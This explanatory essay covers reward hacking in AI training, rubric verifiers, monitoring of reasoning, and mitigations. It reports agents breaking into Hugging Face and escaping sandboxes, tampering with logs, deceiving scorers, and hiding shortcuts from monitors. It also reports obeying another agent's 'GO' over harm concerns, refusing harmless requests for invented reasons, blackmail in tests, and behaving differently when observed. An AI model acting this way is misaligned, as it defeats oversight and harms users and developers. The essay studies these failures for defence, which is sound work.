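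In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show whether the penalty also limited the rise in shortcuts, which might have exceeded 26% without it. The size of the effect may differ between developers. Cheng notes that Gemini models generally have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, which could make it easier for them to leave things out.

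The result makes sense because a model can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts, and it loses no reward by doing so. If it stopped taking them, it would lose reward on every task it can't solve honestly. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Penalizing only a model's final output may still make its reasoning less informative. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes training models this way in simple artificial settings. When the penalty was for admitting to a certain kind of cheating in the output, the models also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

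### When a route check helps and when it teaches concealment

How well a route check discourages shortcuts depends partly on whether honest work can succeed. Suppose that an accepted answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The model solves the task honestly with probability p, and the check catches a shortcut with probability d. Honest work then earns p on average, while the shortcut earns 1 − d, so honest work pays better only if

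d > 1 − p.

If the model can solve the task half the time, the check has to catch more than half of the shortcuts for honest attempts to get more reward on average than cheating. The threshold rises to 99% if the model can solve the task only once in 100 tries. On an impossible task, even a perfect check leaves cheating and honest failure equally unrewarded, unless the model gets some reward for reporting that the task is impossible.

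Penalizing caught shortcuts lowers the catch rate that the check needs. If a caught shortcut scores −1 instead of 0 and an uncaught one scores 1, a shortcut earns 1 − 2d on average, where d is the fraction caught. Catching just over half of shortcuts is then enough to make taking one worse than doing nothing, even on an impossible task. But the penalty also increases the benefit of hiding a shortcut, and training can change d. In Google's run, a check that notices a shortcut only when the reasoning mentions it could have caught at most 89% of shortcuts at the start and at most 64% at the end.

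When a model can do what a rule asks, believing that someone may inspect how it reached its answer can lead it to comply, the opposite of that belief's effect in the ExploitGym incident. In a transcript published by OpenAI, a model was told not to write code for its intermediate calculations. It considered doing so anyway, reasoned that anyone reading the conversation would see the code run, and decided to follow the instruction. Obeying was easy because it could do the calculations without code. This is only one transcript, and it doesn't show how the model would act unobserved, since the model's reason for obeying was that it might be seen.

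Checks are also harder to evade when software outside the agent's control logs each file the agent opens, as in the benchmark with planted solutions. To hide a visit to a forbidden file, the agent would have to attack the logging system, which is much harder than not mentioning the visit. For very capable agents, the logs need protection from tampering. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its graders read, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of their transcripts, all of them apparently small tests.

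A check on how an answer was reached needs its own specification, which can have gaps like any other. A rule against opening a certain folder is easy to test, but a general rule against shortcuts is harder to test because people often want an agent to find a quicker way. OpenAI says this makes it difficult to draw the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts in training. Even where a program can compute an exact reward for citing the right reasons, as in the access-rule experiment, the reasons a model cites may not be the ones that produced its answer.

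A model's written reasoning is very useful for finding shortcuts, but using it as part of the reward is risky. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* found that a monitor can catch far more reward hacking when it reads a model's reasoning than when it sees only actions and outputs. The ExploitGym agents worked hard to disguise their actions but wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

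When a monitor finds a shortcut in a model's reasoning, developers can repair the task so that the shortcut is no longer rewarded, whether or not the model mentions it. If they instead penalise the model for what it wrote, it may learn to leave the next shortcut out of its reasoning, where they would have been most likely to find it.

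## Open-ended tasks graded by written criteria

Every check described so far tested a question of fact, such as whether a proof was valid or whether an agent had opened a file. Much of what people ask of language models can't be graded this way. A good answer to why pregnancy can cause anaemia, for example, is true, clear and thorough enough, and explains when to see a doctor. No program can decide whether an answer has the right mix of these qualities, and doctors may disagree about it too. A complete check for such work probably doesn't exist.

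Developers often instead use a rubric, which is a list of written criteria for one question, each with a weight. A language model acts as the verifier and marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. For the anaemia question, a rubric might give 5 points for stating that blood plasma increases more than red cells do, 3 for listing at least three symptoms, and 2 for advising the reader to see a doctor. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns 7/10. Some rubrics also list faults, and an answer earns points for avoiding them.

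Narrow criteria are easier to judge than overall quality, and people can inspect each verdict separately. But the reward can still rise without better answers. The verifier may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or an answer may meet the criteria and still be worse because the list leaves something out.

### When the verifier credits too much

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Any difference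 between the verifier's score and the panel's therefore comes from how they apply the criteria.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly credited. They calculated how much of this new credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Field | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credit the whole panel rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
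| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The levels in the last column are hard to interpret, because an unreliable verifier may credit a borderline criterion at one step and not at the next, regardless of what the model has learned. The share also rises when real improvement slows. But as the share rose under the weak verifier, the gap between that verifier's score and the panel's also grew. Two larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine.

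Training with the weak verifier still improved the model. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 and ended at 0.277. The model trained with the strong verifier ended at 0.316.

The panel's grades can also be wrong. On a different set of answers, the researchers measured how well graders agreed with medical and science experts. The panel members and GPT-OSS-120B each scored about 80 out of 100, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. The five-point gap between GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how differently the two verifiers would behave in training.

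Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the 53,447 cases, and the proportions barely changed during training. In practice a judge may have several such biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore plant known biases in a judge and watch for when a model starts to exploit them.

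Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They showed the model the rubric, let it answer, and measured how likely the same model was to write that answer without the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the verifier's own score kept rising until the end or close to it. The proof that a training record cannot reveal accepted errors does not rule out such a warning sign, because the measure also uses the text of the criteria. It offers no guarantee, but developers could have used it to decide roughly when to stop training.

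### When the list leaves something out

To look for the other problem, the researchers took the medical model trained with the strong verifier and compared its answers with those of the original model. With the rubric in hand, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

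| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of formatting, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose by 14.9 percentage points, which added about 13 points to its score. The share of "avoid this" criteria that it met fell by 2.0 percentage points, which lowered its score by less than 0.2 points. Its answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among versions of an answer to the same question, those that met more of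 the "include this" criteria tended to contain more false claims, but only because they made more claims overall; the proportion that were false was no higher.

This evidence is correlational, and nobody has yet rerun the training with rebalanced rubrics to test the explanation. The judges' instructions may also have exaggerated the drop. Judges had to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges instructed to value coverage might have given higher ratings. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

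Better verification reduced both problems but solved neither. In a comparison of all four runs, whose figures differ slightly from the table's, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best run, the judges without a rubric preferred the trained model to the original only 37.6% of the time. The strong verifier removed most of the false credit, but the remaining problem was mainly in the list of criteria, and a verifier cannot fix that by applying the list more accurately.

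Developers can try to improve the list of criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random selection of criteria at each training step. Dropping criteria can stop a model from relying on any one of them, but it can't reward a quality that isn't on the list. Several older arguments suggest that some qualities will always be missing from the list.

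### Effort moves to what is measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who can measure only part of a job. One of their examples is paying teachers based on test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover.

In the model, a worker divides time among equally tiring tasks and is happy to work up to some number of hours without extra pay. Suppose a builder will willingly work 10 hours, and the customer can measure speed but not care. For simplicity, let the value of the job be the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. On a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to refuse a request to split the time evenly, so the job is worth 5 × 5 = 25. If the customer adds a bonus for speed, the builder spends every hour on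 speed because it pays better than care, and the job is worth nothing, even if the builder now works 12 hours.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract pays only a wage, among contracts that pay a wage plus an amount proportional to measured performance. The result depends on the tasks competing for attention. If working on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive.

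A language model doesn't get tired, but its answers can still involve trade-offs. For example, covering more topics almost always makes an answer longer, though not necessarily less accurate. The remedy of a fixed wage transfers less well to models, because people do some useful work anyway, whereas a model learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every output. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw the milder lesson that developers may sometimes do better to leave an easily measured result out of the reward if other important results cannot be rewarded.

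### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly argue that a reward function resembles a contract. An ideal contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every situation. Real contracts fall short because people can't foresee every situation, thinking and drafting cost money, and courts can't verify some relevant facts. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday is incomplete, since the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas. Developers face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard faulty rewards as routine and largely unavoidable.

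Contracts still work because laws and customs fill the gaps. Suppose a worker is paid for each box they carry across a room, and a vase appears in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing future work or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries has no reason to avoid the vase.

Adding a rule about vases wouldn't solve the problem. If the boxes held equipment that injured patients urgently needed, most people would accept a broken vase, unless perhaps it was sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need something outside the reward, and suggest building AI that can predict which actions a community would condemn. Their argument therefore counts against trying to write a complete list of criteria, but it supports using a grader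 that can fill gaps as a court does.

### A reward that omits something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when an omission becomes ruinous. They describe the world by a number of attributes that people care about, and assume the following:

- True value is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- Resources are limited and every attribute uses some, so once the limit is reached, one attribute can rise only if another falls.
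- The reward is continuous and increases with each attribute it includes, but it omits at least one.
- The optimiser pushes the reward as high as it can go.

If the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because the optimiser could otherwise lower it further and use the freed resources to gain more reward.

The main theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee that optimising an incomplete reward ends with true value at or below any chosen level, however low. The first is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that, for every level of value, the possible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second condition is also necessary. Without it, there is some incomplete reward that an optimiser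 can push to its limit while true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

An example shows how the decline happens. Suppose an answer has two nonnegative attributes, coverage x and readability y. Its true value is x + y, and the attributes must satisfy x² + y² ≤ 100. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same formulas with four attributes to model a content recommendation system.) The reward counts only coverage.

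| Coverage (the reward) | Readability | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Rewarding coverage helps at first, because the answer starts with too little of it. Once coverage passes 7.1, each further gain reduces readability enough to make the answer worse overall, and it ends up worse than it began. The medical model trained with the strong verifier also ended with better coverage and a lower overall rating.

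The loss in the example is limited because readability can't fall below zero. True value can fall without limit only if the omitted attribute can keep getting worse and each drop frees more resources for the rewarded one. When the loss is limited, optimizing an incomplete reward can even raise true value. An answer that starts with 3 of each attribute, for a total value of 6, also ends at 10. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every incomplete rubric makes answers worse, and a developer who stops optimizing early can keep the gains.

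Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can avoid the decline by changing the reward as they go. At each stage, they reward the attributes that add the most value for the resources used. In the example, they reward coverage until it reaches 7.1, and then readability. This works only if the optimiser wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to respond, and if people notice that readability is suffering. An incomplete reward can therefore work if people keep revising it, even where it would fail if they left it alone.

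### Information that does not exist yet

Revising a reward requires someone to know what it should have been, and sometimes nobody does. For example, doctors may disagree about whether an answer should mention a rare risk if doing so will frighten most readers and save a few, and the right choice may depend on details no one has considered. A reward that is right for every possible output would require a decision on each such case, including cases that arise only because a model has found a strange new way to score well.

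Training the verifier to catch the model's tricks can bring up doubtful outputs, but people still have to decide which are acceptable. The model can also collect as many verdicts as the developers' computers can produce, while the verifier learns what people want from a limited number of human judgements. Each judgement may apply to many new cases, but it won't necessarily apply correctly to the unusual outputs that training favours.

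This argument rules out perfect rewards for open-ended work, but it leaves a lot of room for better ones. Nobody needed more information to know that OpenAI's agents were wrong to break into Hugging Face, but the grader checked only for the flag.

### Judges that work without a list

One reply to these arguments is that a good grader doesn't need a complete list of criteria. An experienced doctor can tell that a rambling answer is worse than a short, correct one, even if no written rule forbids rambling. If a language model understands what people want as well as the doctor does, developers can ask for its overall judgement, which should improve as models do.

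Mahmoud and colleagues' results give this reply some support. When the three judges were allowed to consider more than the rubric, they noticed faults in the trained model's answers. The rubric had therefore kept faults they could detect out of the score.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from law in *JudgmentBench*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers then either scored the work with expert-written rubrics or chose the better of two pieces. Rankings from the choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the rubrics, and choosing took less than half as long as scoring. The advantage of choosing also held when language models did the grading.

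The high correlation came from pooling about 50 choices per task, however, and training seldom has that many judgements of each output. A single choice was much less reliable. It matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, which was still better than the rubrics' 54.2%. Developers would also find it harder to see where a judge had gone wrong from an overall preference than from a list of verdicts.

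Yang and colleagues didn't train a model against these judgements, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested overall judgements in training in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard, taught smaller models to imitate its scores, and used them as judges to train other models. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, the trained models came close to full marks from them, while the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave those models fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving one judge rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B made it more accurate but did not prevent the trained model from exploiting it.

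Models trained against judges that had also learned to imitate the standard's reasoning scored highly with the standard too, but the researchers read the answers and found that the models had learned to mislead both the judges and the standard. One model refused harmless requests for invented reasons and vouched for its own refusals. The standard kept giving it high marks even after the researchers rewrote the instructions to warn against this pattern. The same model also beat the baseline about 90% of the time on a separate creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

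This model had improved by the usual measure, which compares the training judge with a stronger one. Only reading its answers showed that it had not. A panel of frontier judges could also miss such a failure if the same trick worked on every judge.

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both date from 2025, and this trick may not work on today's best models. Better judges will probably detect more of what written criteria omit. But like the mathematics judges described earlier, they may become more accurate on ordinary answers and still be easy to fool.

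## Safety strategies that rely on verifiable rewards

Developers who train on verifiable rewards must handle the errors their checks still accept. They can repair the check, get outside information about which passes are right, give the model an honest alternative to cheating, require a proof, or try to shape the model's aims directly. Most of these strategies need only the weakest form of convergence, in which passing the check coincides with achieving the outcome on the training tasks. Relying on the model where no check exists also requires the stronger claims about its conduct or aims to be true.

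### Finding and closing gaps

The most common strategy is to look for outputs that pass the check without achieving the outcome, then change the check so that those outputs fail. Developers can have models attack the graders before training and can read what the model does during training. If they find and close every gap, the narrow form of convergence follows. The experiment with the train puzzles showed that closing even one gap can remove the behaviour that exploited it.

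The largest developers have had mixed results against reward hacking. OpenAI had invested heavily in finding and patching reward hacks before the Hugging Face incident. Most of the hacks it sees are still simple, such as looking up an answer on a public website, but it reports that they have grown more complex as its models have improved.

That trend supports a general argument against patching. A model with more tools and longer tasks has more ways to pass the check without achieving the outcome. Training searches for these gaps with more and more computing power, while people close them one at a time. Suppose a model can reach 100 gaps and its developers close 90. If the next model can reach 1,000 and the developers again close 90%, 100 remain open instead of 10. To keep up, developers have to improve at finding gaps as quickly as the models do.

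Developers can train the grader against the model. When the model finds a wrong output that passes, the grader learns to reject it and to propose new tests for similar cases. The grader can keep an archive of past cheats, hidden from the model, so a cheat works only if no earlier version of the model has been caught using it. Developers can also pick a grader at random from several that were trained differently, which makes it harder for the model to learn any one grader's blind spots.

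This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real photographs. The second network has photographs known to be real, but a grader has no such supply of certain examples. Unless people judge the doubtful outputs, the grader may enforce requirements that aren't part of the task, until the model fills its code with needless precautions or cannot pass at all. The grader and the model may also converge on plausible tests and code that passes them, so that the reward looks good even though both ignore part of the task.

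The argument is convincing for agents with wide access to computers and for open-ended work, where new gaps keep appearing. It is much weaker where the number of possible gaps is small. For example, a complete check for a sorted list accepts no wrong answers, so further optimisation cannot find one that passes. Developers also do not always need to close every gap, because a model that can solve its tasks honestly may never find a rare and difficult cheat.

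Finding gaps may also become harder because developers often find them by reading a model's reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team is working on monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words.

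### Auditing a sample of accepted outputs

A training record cannot show which passes are wrong, but a person or a better check can examine some of them. Moya and colleagues use the resulting labels to change the direction of training, a method they call projected audit correction.

Let p_G be the probability of a right answer and p_H the probability of a wrong answer that passes the check, so the pass rate is p = p_G + p_H. Ordinary training moves the model's parameters in the direction g that raises p fastest. The correction adds four steps.

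1. An auditor labels some accepted outputs as right or wrong.
2. From the wrong ones, the method computes h, the direction that would make those errors more likely fastest. Moving against h makes them rarer, but it can make right answers rarer too, because both depend on the same parameters.
3. The method therefore removes the part of h that lies along g, which leaves h⊥ = h − (h·g / ‖g‖²) g. This direction is at right angles to g, so a small move along it does not change the pass rate.
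4. Training then follows g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

At any moment, the correction doesn't change how fast the pass rate grows, so any probability it removes from accepted errors goes to right answers. For example, if the pass rate rises by 1 percentage point per unit of time while accepted errors fall by 2, right answers must rise by 3.

The main theorem assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model produces. Accepted errors then become rarer and right answers more common whenever

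λ‖h⊥‖² > h·g.

The left side is the effect of the correction, and the right side is the rate at which the verifier's reward would otherwise make accepted errors more common. If the correction also stays strong enough throughout training, the hacked share q obeys

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here κ measures how strongly the correction can act in proportion to the hacked share, and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors. The term with the initial share q(0) fades, while the other approaches D / (4λκ). For example, if D is 0.4 and λκ is 1, the limit is 10%, and doubling λ halves it as long as D and κ stay the same. Under the theorem, cheating is therefore limited but not necessarily eliminated.

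Moya and colleagues first tried the method in a small simulation where half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start. Ordinary training and a penalty that used only the verifier's reward both made accepted errors more common. Moving directly against h, without removing its component along g, at first made both errors and correct answers rarer. The projected correction reduced errors and increased correct answers throughout. Auditing a larger share of responses left fewer errors at the end.

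They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that ended in the right two digits but began with wrong ones, so the model could pass by copying it. Before this training, the model had learned from a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and 40% answers that it would reject.

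| Training | Right answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 2.2% |
| Verifier, with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 95.2% |
| Verifier, with all accepted answers audited | 97.2% |

The verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers from the model in the top row, so its reward was almost perfect.

Partial auditing works because the method gives more weight to the errors it finds. If it audits a random quarter of the accepted answers, each error it finds counts four times, which gives the right direction on average. If it audits one in 100, each error counts 100 times, but it finds none in many batches, so the estimate becomes very noisy. This noise limits how rare developers can make audits.

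The audits in the experiment were exact because a program could compute the right digits. Real auditors make mistakes, and the guarantee does not cover errors that they repeatedly miss. Such errors earn the same reward as right answers and the correction misses them, so training could shift the model from errors the auditors catch to errors they miss. Audits also cannot help where nobody can say what a right answer is.

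Auditing is most useful when a good check exists but is too slow or expensive to run on every output. For example, an expert might need an hour to review a code change that tests can check in seconds. Combining the tests with expert audits can bring results on the training tasks much closer to the intended outcome, but it does not settle what the model is aiming for.

### Letting the agent report a broken task

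Better checks and audits don give a model anything useful to do when a task is impossible. OpenAI names the lack of a safe exit as one of the main causes of its July incident, in which the agents that reasoned the longest did most of the damage. The company is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, but its August 2026 account of this work includes no results.

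An obvious danger is that models will call every hard task impossible. Take the earlier example in which a solved task or an undetected shortcut earns 1, a caught shortcut earns 0, and the check catches a fraction d of shortcuts. Suppose that a report earns b if a judge upholds it and nothing otherwise. On an impossible task, a report that the judge is sure to uphold pays better than a shortcut if

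b > 1 − d.

On a task that the model can solve with probability p, honest work pays better than a false report if

p > f × b,

where f is the probability that the judge upholds a false report. If the check catches 60% of shortcuts and b is 0.5, reporting beats cheating on impossible tasks. But on a task that the model solves once in 100 tries, the judge has to uphold fewer than 2% of false reports. As with accepted errors, a small error rate in the judge matters most on the hardest tasks.

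Requiring evidence from the agent makes judging easier. The agent might have to show that a file is missing, point to a test that contradicts the instructions, or ask one precise question whose answer would let it continue. A fast judge can settle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a slower, more capable judge, and then to a person if needed.

The agent can also state the probability r that the judge will uphold its report. Its penalty is (r − o)², where o is 1 if the judge upholds the report and 0 if not. Statisticians call this the Brier score. If the true probability is s, the average penalty is

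s(1 − r)² + (1 − s)r² = (r − s)² + s(1 − s),

which is smallest when r equals s. An agent with a 10% chance of success has an average penalty of 0.09 if it says 10%, and 0.73 if it says 90%. Exaggerating therefore doesn't pay.

This penalty also discourages reporting, because an agent that never reports anything never incurs it. To counter this, the training program can sometimes ask for the probability when the agent has not made a report, and score that answer too. Developers can also plant tasks they know are impossible. They need both methods, since an agent might learn to recognise the planted tasks and report only those.

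Developers must also reward successful reports. If they only drop the broken task from training, a model is still rewarded for cheating on it undetected but not for reporting it honestly, so training continues to favour cheating.

Reports also help developers find gaps, because the agent is often the first to notice that a test is wrong. But some faults are easier to give evidence for than others. It takes a moment to confirm that a file is missing, whereas showing that a particular security flaw can't be exploited may be harder than exploiting one that can. Many of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed were of this harder kind.

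After the work is done, developers can also ask the model to list any shortcuts it took and give it a separate reward based only on whether the list is accurate. Admitting a shortcut then doesn't reduce the model's reward, unlike in Google's accidental run, where mentioning one led to a penalty. The reward for the list must not affect how the model learns to do the task, or the model could learn to take shortcuts so that it can report them.

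### Relying on proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, would replace evidence from tests with proof. It combines a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets that specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls a drug pump. In its world model, a patient's body removes half of the drug every hour, and under its specification, the amount in the body must never exceed 10 units. The controller gives at most 5 units an hour. If the amount is at most 10 now, after an hour it is at most 10/2 + 5 = 10, so the limit holds forever. The proof covers every sequence of doses the controller can give, including ones that have never been tested.

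Suppose one patient has kidney disease and removes only a quarter of the drug each hour. If the pump adds 5 units an hour, the amount in the body rises towards 20, the level at which the body removes 5 units an hour. The proof is still valid and the verifier made no mistake, but the patient receives a dangerous dose because the world model was wrong.

The main objection to the strategy is that a guarantee about an AI system's effects, unlike a theorem about numbers, requires a description of the physical world, and nobody has an accurate model of how people and institutions will react to what the system does. The specification can also be weak, as many formal specifications of programs are.

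AI has already removed another obstacle, the labour of writing the proofs. The machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the verified compression library show how much of this work models can now do. This makes the strategy more practical for systems that people can describe precisely, such as pumps, access rules and parts of a computer's software, but it does little for an assistant that gives people advice.

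Proof could also help to contain a model during training. OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes by combining previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied software packages. A proof that this service could never forward a request to the internet would have ruled out that route, provided that the proof also covered the software and hardware the service ran on. This strategy needs only the weakest form of convergence, and only for the requirement that the proof covers. It would not depend on whether the model was trying to escape.

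### Shaping what the model aims at

For work that no proof covers, developers can try to influence the model's disposition directly by training it on examples and explanations of good conduct. They hope it will then behave well even where it could pass a check by cheating or where nobody checks its work.

This is worth trying partly because cheating may spread beyond the tasks that reward it. Moya and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, as evidence that learned hacking can grow into broader misalignment. The study also found that telling the model the cheat was permitted reduced the spread to other misconduct. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a cheat teaches the model to break rules only if the cheat is against the rules. The model is still rewarded for a permitted cheat, though, so developers who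 want the task done properly still have to repair the check.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of teaching a model to behave well. They used fictional situations in which an AI agent can advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of text:

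| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person with an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

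Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Including the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. For the conversations in the last row, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

The model trained on the conversations also behaved better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on situations like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such situations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. As with other checks, training a model on cases similar to a safety test can improve its score without improving its behaviour in general.

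Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. Together these lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it didn't test whether the benefits survive rewards for cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in tasks that encourage it.

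Other evidence on such documents is mixed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of their intended behaviour before giving them examples of that behaviour. Two models given identical examples could acquire different values, depending on which specification the documents described. Earlier training can therefore help determine which disposition a model acquires when several fit its later training equally well, as it did for the agents in the maze experiments.

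OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results for one model. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs. Differences in the two companies' later training may partly explain why one saw lasting effects and the other did not.

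Anthropic's view has also become more cautious. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The evidence suggests that this strategy sometimes works very well, but that developers can't yet rely on it.

Pressure from another agent can also override a model's decision to avoid harm. During the July incident, one of OpenAI's agents reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

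### Why good dispositions and good checks depend on each other

A model's disposition would still matter even if checks were nearly complete. If one task in 10,000 had a check with a gap that a model could exploit, a model that does ten million tasks a day would encounter 1,000 such gaps daily. A model that aims to pass the check may exploit many of them, whereas one that aims at the outcome has no reason to. The difference is likely to be larger in ordinary use, where there is often no check at all.

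But a model's good disposition needs protection during training, because a faulty check puts honest work at a disadvantage. Kutasov and colleagues therefore say developers must also make their rewards consistent with the constitution. Teaching a model honesty early may delay its first cheat and give developers more time to find the flaw in the check, but it doesn't remove that disadvantage.

Developers also need checks to tell whether a disposition has changed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the scores on public safety benchmarks to improve the method. The agents' best results beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to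 eight hours each. These results also held up on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and on models more than four times as large.

The researchers chose these problems partly because they could use a benchmark, rather than a fallible human judge, to decide whether a method worked. The search for better dispositions therefore also relied on a verifiable reward. Testing the methods on other benchmarks and larger models guards against those that only raise the original score. It helps less against a method that teaches models to recognise when they are being tested, because such a model could do well on every benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 took a planted shortcut far less often when told that it was in a benchmark, so developers have to take that possibility seriously.
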